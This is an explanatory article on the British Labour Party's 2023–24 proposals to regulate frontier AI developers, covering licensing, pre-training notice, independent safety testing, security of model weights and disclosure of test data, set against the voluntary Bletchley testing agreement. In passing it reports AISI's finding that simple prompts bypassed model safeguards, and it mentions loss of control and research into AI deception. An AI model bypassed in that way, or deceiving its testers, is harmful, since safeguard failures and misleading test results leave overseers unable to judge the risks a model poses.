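# Labour's frontier AI proposals in opposition and their route into the 2024 manifesto and King's Speech

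## Frontier AI, the Bletchley testing agreement and the steps from promise to law

In 2023 and 2024 the British Labour Party, then in opposition, proposed legal duties for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The duties were to replace a voluntary agreement on safety testing that the Conservative government had reached with those companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Labour first suggested a licence, then proposed a list of duties backed by law. Its manifesto for the July 2024 general election included one sentence on the subject. After Labour won, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 included a vaguer sentence and named no AI bill.

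Keir Starmer led Labour throughout and became prime minister in July 2024. Lucy Powell, the party's digital spokesperson in 2023 according to Cyber Daily, proposed the licence. After the election she became Leader of the House of Commons, the minister who manages the government's business there. Peter Kyle became shadow technology secretary, the opposition's spokesperson on the technology department, in September 2023 and Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2024. Matt Rodda was the shadow minister for AI in Kyle's team. Chi Onwurah was a shadow science minister and later chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises the technology department. The Conservative Michelle Donelan ran that department under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak until the election.

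### What frontier AI meant, and why governments wanted to test it

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, gave a working definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow one does a single job, such as predicting the structure of proteins. In autumn 2023 the obvious example of frontier AI was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

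A system that counts as frontier AI in 2023 stops counting once better ones appear, even if it has not changed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that the term was contested and gave the new testing body a wider remit that included narrow systems with high potential for harm. In February 2024, the government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) used the term "highly capable general-purpose AI" when discussing possible new rules and put powerful narrow systems in a separate category. One of its examples of misuse nonetheless involved a narrow model, a drug-discovery system that someone could use to design harmful compounds.

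The summit focused mainly on misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, meaning advanced systems that no longer act as people intend. Both dangers are hard to judge from outside because even developers learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's appointed representative for the summit, explained its timing to MPs on 8 November in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had cost a rumoured $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could predict which abilities would appear. By default, the new models would also be available to a very broad range of people.

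The case for testing models before release does not by itself explain why governments should do it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, complained that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Clifford gave the committee two further reasons. Companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that they would need to test for the worst cases. They also compete with one another, and once a company has rivals in the market, each further month of testing is a month without sales. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, mostly in-house, but it had no serious rival in chatbots at the time. Clifford was arguing from companies' incentives rather than from any recorded lapse, and he called OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 responsible.

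### The Bletchley testing agreement

The summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two texts. On the first day, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller session chaired by Sunak produced the testing agreement, which Labour later called the "voluntary code".

The UK government published the Bletchley testing agreement as *Safety Testing* (2023), an unsigned chair's statement, which is the host's record of what a meeting concluded. It lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted these as nine companies, because Google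 owns DeepMind. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours releasing models openly, and Elon Musk's xAI.

China took no part in this session, although its minister attended a parallel one that day. Clifford denied there had been any disagreement. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western companies did not serve customers inside it. The British government also did not think it could discuss intrusive security testing with a state that was not a long-standing security partner.

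The agreement is softly worded, with those present having "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests and to find technical fixes for the problems they reveal. Governments have a growing role in ensuring that models developed in their countries are evaluated externally. They plan to build up the staff and skills for this work and to share the results with other countries where it is safe.

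Officials described the agreement in firmer terms than its text does. In a ministerial statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), the technology department reported that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access for tests before release and cited the statement as proof, but the word "access" does not appear in it. Evidence of that promise comes from other sources. Three leading developers had offered access to the British government earlier in 2023, and officials were still negotiating the detailed contracts in November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

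The list of things the companies did not agree to is longer:

- They did not agree to hand over model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. Clifford said the government had not asked for them. Its testers wanted a model in the form the public would get: through a chatbot if the company was selling a chatbot, and in full only if the company meant to publish it in full.
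- They did not agree to a minimum period for outside testing, or to wait for the outcome before releasing a model, or to hold back a model that did badly.
- They did not agree to give governments the results of their own safety tests. The passage about sharing outcomes concerns what governments find and pass to one another.
- They did not agree to tell anyone before they began to train a new model.

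The statement also sets up no body to judge whether a company has done its part, and no penalty if it has not. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", though the government believed they had entered into it in good faith. The UK government's press release for the day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, one of the participating countries. He welcomed voluntary commitments but added that they would not be meaningful without more accountability. How far the companies kept to the agreement afterwards became part of Labour's argument for a law.

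### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the same day, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). It was Britain's own testing body, and its job was to evaluate advanced models, research AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had set up inside the technology department that spring with £100 million, and it kept the taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs a week after the launch that he would not yet call it fully operational.

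In the institute's founding paper, the UK government said that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations had no pass mark, and information would be exchanged voluntarily. All of its testing depended on access to the models, which only the companies could give. Ministers said they would "seek" that access. AISI therefore had no power to demand a model or a document, delay a launch or fine anyone. It also lacked a statutory footing, meaning that no Act of Parliament had created it or defined its functions, so a later minister could close it or change its purpose without legislation. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

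### The Conservative position

The agreement fitted a policy that the Conservatives had settled in March 2023, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). This was a white paper, a document in which a government sets out its policy and often asks for comments before it legislates. Ministers chose to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, and to leave the work to existing regulators such as those for medicines, data protection and competition. These regulators were to apply five principles:

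- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Ministers would not put the principles on a statutory footing "initially". They expected to introduce a legal duty to have due regard to the principles when Parliament had time, but said they might drop the idea if the system worked without it. The duty would have applied to regulators, not the companies building models. Ministers also ruled out a new AI regulator.

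This leaves a gap in the oversight of frontier AI. A medicines regulator can check an AI product that diagnoses disease, but no sector regulator is responsible for the training of a model that has no particular use yet. Mian acknowledged this gap to the committee, saying that it had been "on the safety side" and that the government was filling it with AISI and the summit, both of which relied on expertise and goodwill.

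On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak defended the absence of AI legislation, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He said this was a point of principle, a presumption in favour of innovation, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At his closing press conference on 2 November, he said that legislation takes time and the government needed to move faster. But he also said that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, once testing had supplied the evidence, as the Guernsey Press reported in *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

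The committee doubted that waiting was safe. It had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the King's Speech of 7 November 2023 did not include one. The committee's chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, pointed out that this was the last legislative programme before the election and that the next chance to legislate would come in 2025. In February 2024 the UK government went a little further than Sunak had, setting out a case for targeted, binding requirements on the small number of organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems. It promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". By then both main parties accepted that some developers would one day face legal duties, but they disagreed about when, and about whether the country already knew enough to write them.

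### Announcement, manifesto, King's Speech, bill

The weakest commitment a British party can make to a policy is an announcement in opposition. Kyle made one on the evening the summit closed, promising that a Labour government would urgently introduce binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI (LBC, *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, 2023). Such a promise has no legal effect, and the party can amend it or quietly drop it. It may not even outlast the shadow minister who made it. Powell, for example, had floated her licence only months before Kyle took over the technology brief.

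A manifesto is the programme a party publishes for a general election. The leadership approves it, every candidate stands on it, and voters and opponents can hold the party to its text. No court will enforce it, though it carries some constitutional weight in Parliament. Not every promise in it needs a law. LabourList's *King's Speech 2024* (2024) noted that the new government's bills covered the legislative parts of its manifesto, while many commitments on tax and spending would wait for the Budget.

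The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. As the Hansard Society's *What is the King’s Speech?* explains, the government writes the speech and the monarch reads it out. It sets out the laws that ministers intend to propose in that session, and the government publishes background briefing notes alongside it that describe each planned bill. The speech and notes of July 2024 contained 40 bills, the highest number since 2005, according to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King’s Speech?*. Four of these were to be published first as drafts, for comment before their formal introduction.

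Announcing a bill in the King's Speech signals intent but does not guarantee that the government will introduce it. The Conservatives announced "Martyn's law", on security at public venues, in their last King's Speech and never introduced it. The Institute for Government notes that a government may also bring in bills the speech did not mention, and the speech customarily refers to "other measures". The day after the 2024 speech, Powell (2024), in *2024 Statement on the Government’s Legislative Programme*, gave the Commons the titles of the planned bills and also said that other measures would follow. That phrase alone is little evidence that a particular bill is planned. When Clark suggested in November 2023 that it might cover an AI bill, Mian replied that there were no current plans for legislation.

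A bill is the text of a proposed law. Until ministers publish one, nobody outside government can know whom a promised duty would cover, who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. A bill binds no company until both Houses of Parliament pass it and the monarch gives royal assent, which makes it an Act. Most bills that have not become Acts when Parliament dissolves for an election are lost. The Conservatives' bills to create a football regulator and to ban smoking by people born after 2008 were both lost this way in 2024, and Labour, which wanted both measures, had to introduce new bills.

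## The first proposal: a licence to build advanced AI

Labour made its first proposal in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit. Lucy Powell, then its spokesperson for digital, culture, media and sport, told the Guardian that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Fox News quoted her as favouring a system "where you have to have a license in order to build these models", and she gave medicines and nuclear power as examples. She worried mainly that no law governed how companies built, managed or controlled large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. She preferred regulating how companies develop the technology to banning particular tools, an approach she associated with the European Union's handling of facial recognition.

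Powell suggested that an arm's-length body, a public body that works at some distance from ministers, could run the scheme, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). Later in June she discussed the idea with Tech Monitor, which described a new regulator that would license foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many products. She said the regulator could examine these models before release and catch problems such as copyright violations and algorithmic discrimination before they affected the public.

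These accounts leave it unclear when a company would need permission. It would need a licence to build a model before training started, but an examination before release could take place after training. Powell did not say whether she wanted one or both, or whether the regulator would license a company once or each of its models separately. She also did not say how capable a model had to be before the rules applied.

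The Labour leader, Keir Starmer, told the London Tech Week conference on 13 June that Britain was "nowhere near where we need to be" on AI regulation (Hughes, 2023, *Starmer says UK needs to be prepared for 'rapid change' with AI*). He said that medicine, law and finance had some rules of their own but that there was no overarching framework, and he expected AI to affect jobs within 12 to 18 months. He also said that "foundation AI needs regulation", in Britain and internationally, and that Labour would want something broader than the government's principles. Tech Monitor, reporting those remarks, added that this could include licensing, but it did not quote Starmer asking for a licence. He made the general case again at a UK-India summit in Westminster, where he called AI a "force for good" that still lacked regulation (City AM, 2023, *AI can be 'force for good' but needs regulation, says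 Keir Starmer*). Starmer therefore supported regulating the models themselves, but there is no record of him endorsing Powell's licensing proposal.

### How a licence differs from registration, notice and disclosure

A licence is official permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, use this definition and add that a regulator normally carries out a substantial review before it grants one. Suppose a company plans to start training a new model on 1 March. What it must do depends on the kind of rule:

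- **Disclosure:** the company has to reveal certain information, such as what data it used or how the model performed in tests. It can train and release the model whatever the information shows.
- **Notice:** the company has to tell the government about its plan before 1 March. It can then start on time without waiting for a reply.
- **Registration:** the company has to enter itself or the model on an official list and supply set details. It may face a penalty for failing to register, but once it has filed the details it can go ahead.
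- **Licence:** the company has to apply, and the regulator decides. If the regulator refuses, or has not decided by 1 March, starting to train the model is against the law.

The descriptions of disclosure and registration broadly follow *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), although that paper uses "disclosure" only for information given to the public. In 2024, Labour proposed the disclosure of test results to the government.

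A scheme's name is a poor guide to what it does. Pesticide makers in the United States "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, so Guha and colleagues count this as a registration rule that works as a licence. A duty to notify officials would also become a licence if the company had to wait for them to agree. Early government access to a model does not amount to licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

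A regulator that grants a licence can also withdraw it. A company that loses its licence has to stop the licensed work, whereas one that breaks a disclosure rule might pay a fine and carry on. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license advanced AI, Senator Lindsey Graham supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", as Guha and colleagues recount.

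### The comparison with medicines and nuclear power

Medicines regulators grant permission near the end of a product's development. Guha and colleagues describe the process for a vaccine in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does similar work in Britain:

1. The manufacturer studies the vaccine in the laboratory and then in trials on people.
2. It sends the regulator the results, along with information about itself and a draft of the label.
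3. The regulator reviews the evidence and may inspect the manufacturer.
4. If the regulator approves the vaccine, the company can sell it.

Nuclear regulators step in much earlier. In Britain, a company needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation before it can build a reactor. To get one, the company has to show that it is fit to run the site and can manage the hazards. The regulator can then hold the project at later stages, such as the start of operation, until it is satisfied. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets the public comment and take part in hearings on commercial reactor licences.

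Powell's licence to build a model is closer to the nuclear example, while the pre-release checks she described to Tech Monitor are closer to the medicines one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper published a month after her interview, considers both a licence to deploy a model widely, which it compares with drug approval, and a licence to develop one, which it says is less common in other industries. Its precedents for licensing development include the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States before anyone can test them.

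The paper gives several reasons a licence to deploy might not be enough. Somebody could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and try them on small groups, so a model may have effects well before the public gets it, and some models may never go on general sale. The comparison with nuclear power is strongest here, since in both cases the danger can begin before there is a product to sell. The paper also notes that permission at the development stage is more common where capital spending is large, as it is in training the most advanced models.

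The comparison is weaker on what the regulator would examine. A nuclear inspector knows that the main hazard is a release of radiation and can study a design for ways it might happen. Nobody can study an untrained model this way, because its abilities are still unknown. A regulator deciding whether to let training begin could examine the company's security, plans and record, but not the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* accordingly suggests that a development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training.

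The regulator can test a model once it exists, but in 2023 there was no agreed test for it to pass. A drug trial tests whether a product treats a particular condition and what harm it causes. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and *Frontier AI Regulation* described the methods for finding dangerous abilities as at an early stage, without common standards and too dependent on the evaluator's judgement. The problem remained a year later. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed American approval scheme for frontier AI, lists several main difficulties, none of which it regards as fatal. One is that the regulator may be unable to write conditions that are both complete and achievable. The report proposes that the regulator draw up the requirements during training, while the company plans experiments to show that it meets them.

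Britain also had no regulator to license advanced AI. It had long-established agencies for medicines and nuclear safety, with specialist staff and legal powers, but in June 2023 the AI Safety Institute did not yet exist and the government had ruled out a new AI regulator. Labour would have had to create the body and write its tests while the technology was changing. Medicines and nuclear power are precedents for making companies wait for permission when the possible harm is serious enough, but they are much less useful for deciding when an AI company should get it.

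### Objections to the licence

The first criticism was that Powell had not worked the idea out. On 6 June, Sarah Montague, presenter of BBC radio's *The World at One*, asked her how the scheme would work. Powell said, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", and promised to quickly bring together a group to draw up the rules with the government. Asked whether she had used ChatGPT, she said she had tried to get it to write jokes about the Conservative Party and it had refused. In the Spectator, Isabel Hardman wrote that it was perhaps unfair to single Powell out, since most MPs knew little about AI. Her larger complaint was that Labour kept promising to do things better than the government without explaining how.

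Powell had not settled which activity would require a licence. A licensing rule needs more precision at the outset than most rules do, because it makes an activity illegal without a licence and companies have to know exactly which activity that is. An opposition party can argue for a principle without a finished bill, though, and Parliament often leaves technical standards to a regulator. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, told Tech Monitor that both parties' ideas on AI were more signals of intent than fully thought-through policy.

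Montague also asked whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted, given that Sunak was travelling to Washington for talks that included AI. Powell said Sunak had come to the subject late. The junior technology minister Paul Scully put the government's side more fully in a Commons debate on 29 June (Scully 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that the March white paper was flexible enough to deal with new risks and that industry supported it, after ministers had consulted more than 130 organisations. Powell had a good answer to this, because there was a gap between the sector regulators. She told Tech Monitor that nobody was accountable for how companies built the underlying models or whose data they used.

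Some critics suspected that licensing would suit the largest companies. Croft (2023) noted in *AI development should require a license, says UK's Labour Party* that Powell's interview came only weeks after Altman had asked Congress for regulation. That November, Guha and colleagues argued that a licence could burden smaller developers, hold back useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. They pointed to estimates that occupational licensing can reduce employment and raise prices without necessarily improving quality. They also suggested that some of the companies asking for licences might be worried about competition.

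How serious this is depends on which models need a licence. Few small companies would need one if it covered only models that cost tens of millions of pounds to train, but a licence for every language model would also apply to universities and hobbyists. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, and warned that registering even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that regulation can strengthen established companies and proposes subsidies to help smaller ones comply. Subsidies would reduce a new company's costs, but it would still have to wait for permission.

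*Frontier AI Regulation* also supports a different objection, that a licence would have come too early. The paper makes a detailed case for licensing, but says it is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. Licensing the AI systems of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. The best reply is that a licensing system takes time to set up. Guha and colleagues, who used this point to argue against licensing, estimated that creating the agency, the criteria and the tests would take months, if not years. The delay is a reason to prepare early, perhaps by passing a law that ministers could bring into force later, but it does not show that companies should already have needed permission in 2023.

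The licence was also poorly suited to some of the harms that Powell wanted it to prevent. She spoke of "bias, discrimination, surveillance" and compared the likely disruption to jobs with the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s. Much of this depends on what employers and public bodies do with a model after they buy it. An employer could use a licensed model to monitor its staff or replace them. A licence would have done more about copyright and biased training data, because the developer chooses the data while building the model, but it could not have replaced rules on how people use AI.

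### What became of the idea

The licence may never have been Labour policy. News reports in June attributed it to the party, but party insiders accused Powell of "freelancing" on AI. Starmer had not given Powell a post that matched the government's new technology department, and Tech Monitor found confusion inside Labour about who spoke for which part of the subject. Labour had promised a digital policy paper for May, which might have settled the question, but it had still not appeared by late June.

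Other Labour speeches that summer left the licence out. Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, closed for the opposition in the Commons debate of 29 June and described the government's approach as "hurt first, fix later" (Davies-Jones, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). She asked what ministers thought of regulating foundation models straight away, but did not propose a licence. Powell's own speech on AI in July was about workers' rights, training and biased algorithms. Tech Monitor, which saw the text in advance, did not report a licence proposal in it, noting only that Labour had earlier called for an overall AI regulator.

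Powell became shadow Leader of the Commons in the September reshuffle that gave Peter Kyle the technology brief, LabourList reported. At the party conference in October, Labour's technology spokespeople criticised the coming Bletchley summit for concentrating on existential threats. Davies-Jones wanted more focus on jobs, data privacy, disinformation and bias, and Matt Rodda wanted more on AI's economic potential, according to OpenUK's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI* (2023). Yet as the summit closed a few weeks later, Kyle announced proposals for frontier AI. Companies would have to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests under independent oversight and protect their information, the Morning Star reported, but none of these duties required them to obtain permission.

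Discussion inside the party continued after Kyle's announcement. On 24 November the New Statesman (2023) quoted an industry source who said that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, and who warned that it would need a "tiered approach" to avoid disadvantaging smaller businesses. Labour had still not decided whether to create a new regulator or give more powers to an existing one.

Neither Labour's public statements nor these press reports explain why Kyle's proposals contained no licence. The change of spokesperson may explain it, especially if Powell had been acting largely on her own, and the practical objections may have counted too. A duty to report planned training would give the government some of the early warning that a licence provides, without requiring a regulator to decide whether each model was safe enough to build, and Kyle may have chosen it for that reason.

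## The duties Labour proposed: notice, testing, security and disclosure

Peter Kyle described the duties Labour wanted on three main occasions, and the list changed each time. On 2 November 2023, the evening the Bletchley summit closed, Labour proposed that frontier AI companies should report planned training, carry out safety tests and protect their information. In a BBC interview on 4 February 2024, Kyle promised a "statutory code" that would make companies hand over test data. On 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, he told London Tech Week that the law would cover "safety data" and existing voluntary standards. Labour published no draft bill alongside these statements, so the duties have to be interpreted from a few sentences.

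### The November 2023 package

According to the Independent, a Labour government would make companies report before they trained models "over a certain capability threshold" and carry out safety tests "strengthened by independent oversight". The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* added a third requirement, "tough information security protections". Neither outlet quoted Kyle directly on these duties. He did say the rules would be binding and apply to a "small group of companies", whose models he feared could help people spread false information, interfere with elections or build weapons.

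Kyle also complained that the United States and the European Union were moving ahead of Britain. Three days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full. It required companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to, to keep the federal government informed about:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
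- who held the model weights, and how they protected those
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour

Each of Labour's three duties has a counterpart in the US order, but the order only required companies to give the government information. They had to describe their security and report their test results, whereas Labour wanted to require the security and the tests themselves. Labour's November list did not, however, mention giving test results to the government. Kyle clearly had the American order in mind that day, though there is no evidence that Labour copied it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

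The ideas were familiar in Britain too. A week before Labour's announcement, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had described nine kinds of safety practice for frontier companies, including reporting to government, outside testing and security. Ministers presented these as options and stressed that none was required. Labour's main addition was to propose making some of them compulsory. Labour gave little detail, so the government's paper is a useful guide to what the duties might have involved.

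### Notice before training

The developer would have to give notice before training a model above the threshold. Press reports in February 2024 said the notice would go to the government, but did not specify which part. AISI would have been the obvious choice, since it would need to prepare its own tests.

Labour did not say what a notice should contain. A minimal one might give only the company's name, the start date and a statement that it expected the model to cross the threshold. The practices in *Emerging processes* go much further. Before training, a company would describe the model and its intended uses, the data, and the most computing power it planned to use and where. It would supply evidence from smaller models, its risk assessments, its plans for testing and the dangerous abilities it expected to find. It would also explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk.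 This requirement partly resembles a licence application, even if no official could refuse permission. Labour spoke only of reporting, which fits a shorter notice better.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines how governments could use such information. A testing body that knew when training would end could have its staff ready, which might shorten the tests. Cyber security agencies could help protect the project from spying or sabotage. Officials could also compare a company's figures for training length, computing power, amount of data and expected capability, which should be roughly in proportion. A mismatch would give them reason to question the company.

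The burden on companies would probably be light. Belfield points out that a company about to spend heavily on training already knows when, where and how it will do it. Confidentiality is a bigger concern, because competitors could use training dates to estimate release dates and computing power to estimate costs. Belfield suggests giving the full details to the government and less to the public.

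Labour's threshold for reporting was a level of capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists, so a company would be reporting a forecast. If a model that was expected to stay below the threshold passed it halfway through training, the company would have broken no rule about planned training, but the government would want to know. A well-drafted law would require a report as soon as the company found out. The US order avoided this problem by using computing power, which a company can estimate in advance. It set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while Labour gave no figure of any kind.

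### Safety tests under independent oversight

The developer would have to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Labour did not say who would provide that oversight, and there are at least three plausible readings.

AISI might do the testing itself. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published a week after Kyle's BBC interview, uses language close to Labour's, describing the institute as an "independent evaluator" and "a supplementary layer of oversight". AISI could also run the national security tests that the UK government had argued, in the institute's founding paper, only governments could do. But AISI had only about two dozen researchers in February 2024, and it acknowledged that it could not test every model released. It chose models by estimating their risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the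 model would be. A legal duty covering every model above a threshold would have removed that choice, and AISI might have needed many more staff.

AISI was independent of the companies but not of ministers, since it was part of the technology department. That may not matter much when testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but it matters more if ministers are also seeking investment from the model's developer.

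Alternatively, the law could have required companies to hire accredited auditors, as they do for their accounts. A few specialist organisations already did similar work. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had both helped AISI with demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. Judging by the government's *Emerging processes*, auditors would need enough time, relevant expertise, few conflicts of interest, and versions of the model without its safeguards. But accreditation would have been difficult in 2024, because an accrediting body needs a standard to hold auditors to, and AISI described a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice". An auditor also has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it.

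On the third reading, the company would do its own testing and an outsider would review it. The reviewer might approve the test plan beforehand, watch some of the tests or check the records afterwards. This is the most natural reading of the reported wording, in which companies carry out the tests and independent oversight strengthens them. It would also have been the cheapest. AISI's founding paper said that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results of in-house tests, and a review would have helped with that. But a reviewer who saw only the company's records and could not order new tests would miss any danger the company had not tested for.

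Labour could have combined these approaches by having AISI review the company's work and run a few tests of its own on the most serious risks. Kyle's comments in February suggest this approach. Several outlets reported him saying that the information would help AISI "reassure the public that independently, we are scrutinising what is happening". AISI was therefore the likely overseer, but it is unclear from his comments whether it would have examined the models or the paperwork.

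### Information security

The security duty is the least clear of the three, because almost the only evidence for it is a phrase in the Morning Star. Labour did not say what developers would have to protect, though the duty would presumably apply from the start of training at the latest.

The "information security" Labour proposed most likely meant protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, can remove its safeguards, and is beyond the reach of any testing rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies, lists protecting weights from unauthorised access among the elements they share. The term could also cover training data, the research methods behind the model, and test records that describe how to get dangerous answers from it.

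"Tough" could mean many things. Belfield refers to a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Reaching the top level would be technically difficult and would change how AI companies work, since they would have to vet staff more strictly and further limit who could use their hardware and software. A law might require a particular level, require "appropriate" measures and let a regulator judge them, or only require companies to report what they do, as the US order did.

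Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. A duty to protect weights could apply only until the company chose to publish them, or it could go much further and rule out publication for the most capable models. Labour did not address this. Security can also conflict with outside testing. *Emerging processes* warns that letting evaluators download a model onto their own machines makes theft or leaks more likely, and suggests that they could use it through a controlled connection instead. But it also says evaluators should be able to retrain the model and examine its parts, which is easier with their own copy.

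### The statutory code of February 2024

On the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, Kyle added a duty of disclosure. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* quoted him as saying that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Companies would have to "release all of the test data" and explain what they were testing for. He linked the plan to the slow response to social media.

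The November duties on notice and testing remained. Silicon UK and Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* both reported that companies would also have to tell the government about plans to develop systems above a certain level and test them with "independent oversight". Neither mentioned the security duty. Kyle was in the United States that week to meet officials and technology companies. On the Monday he visited the Department of Commerce, according to Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke (2024) in *Rishi bides his time on AI*. Biden's order had told that department to collect the companies' reports.

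Kyle's term "statutory code" is slightly confusing. In British law, a statutory code of practice is often guidance that an Act requires a minister or regulator to write, and breaking it may not be an offence in itself. Kyle seems to have meant simply that the voluntary arrangement would become law and companies would "have to" comply. The term could describe either duties written into the Act or a general duty in the Act with the details in a separate code, which would be easier to update as testing methods changed.

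The meaning of "test data" is less clear still. One of AISI's early studies helps to show the possibilities. Its researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If a company ran the same test on a new model, "test data" could mean:

- the results, such as the score of 60% and the company's view of whether that was dangerous
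- the raw records, including every answer, the exact instructions the model received, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were switched on
- the test plan, which would set out what the company was looking for, why it chose those questions and what score would worry it

AISI found that people could get past the safeguards on existing models immediately with simple prompts, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. A reassuring score from a model tested with its safeguards on might therefore mean little, and an official who had only the score would not know that.

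In machine learning, "test data" also means the questions or examples that developers set aside to test a model after training. Victor Botev, the technology chief of the AI company Iris.ai, seems to have meant this when he told Computing that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data it used "for testing and training" GPT-4. If companies shared only this data, the government would learn how demanding the tests were but not how the models performed. Kyle must have wanted more than that, since he hoped to see "where this technology is taking us".

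Kyle's word "all" suggests the raw records. But both trade outlets described the proposal as sharing test *results*, and Kyle mentioned the test plan separately when he said companies would tell the government what they were testing for. Raw records from a large set of tests could also contain too many answers for two dozen researchers to read. The most workable version would routinely give AISI the plan and the results, with a right to demand the records behind them. Labour never put it that way, so this is only the most sensible reading of what Kyle said.

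It was also unclear who would receive the data. "Release" usually means publish, but Kyle also said "tell us", and the press took him to mean the government. Publishing everything would have been risky, because detailed methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities might help an attacker. *Emerging processes* distinguishes these methods from a summary of the abilities, which might be useful to the public.

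Kyle used another phrase in the Commons on 21 February, when he said that the United States and the EU had already introduced "mandatory reporting of frontier AI" and asked why Michelle Donelan was waiting for a Labour government to act (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). "Reporting" could mean notice of training, test results or both. Kyle was right about the American order, but the EU had only agreed the text of its AI Act, which was not yet in force. Donelan replied that the government had a plan that was working and the first institute in the world to test models before release.

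### Test results and access to the model

Officials who see only a company's test results learn how its model did on questions the company chose. If they can test the model themselves, they can ask their own questions, including secret ones about weapons that a company could not have written. They can also try to get past the safeguards and check whether the company's account of the model is accurate.

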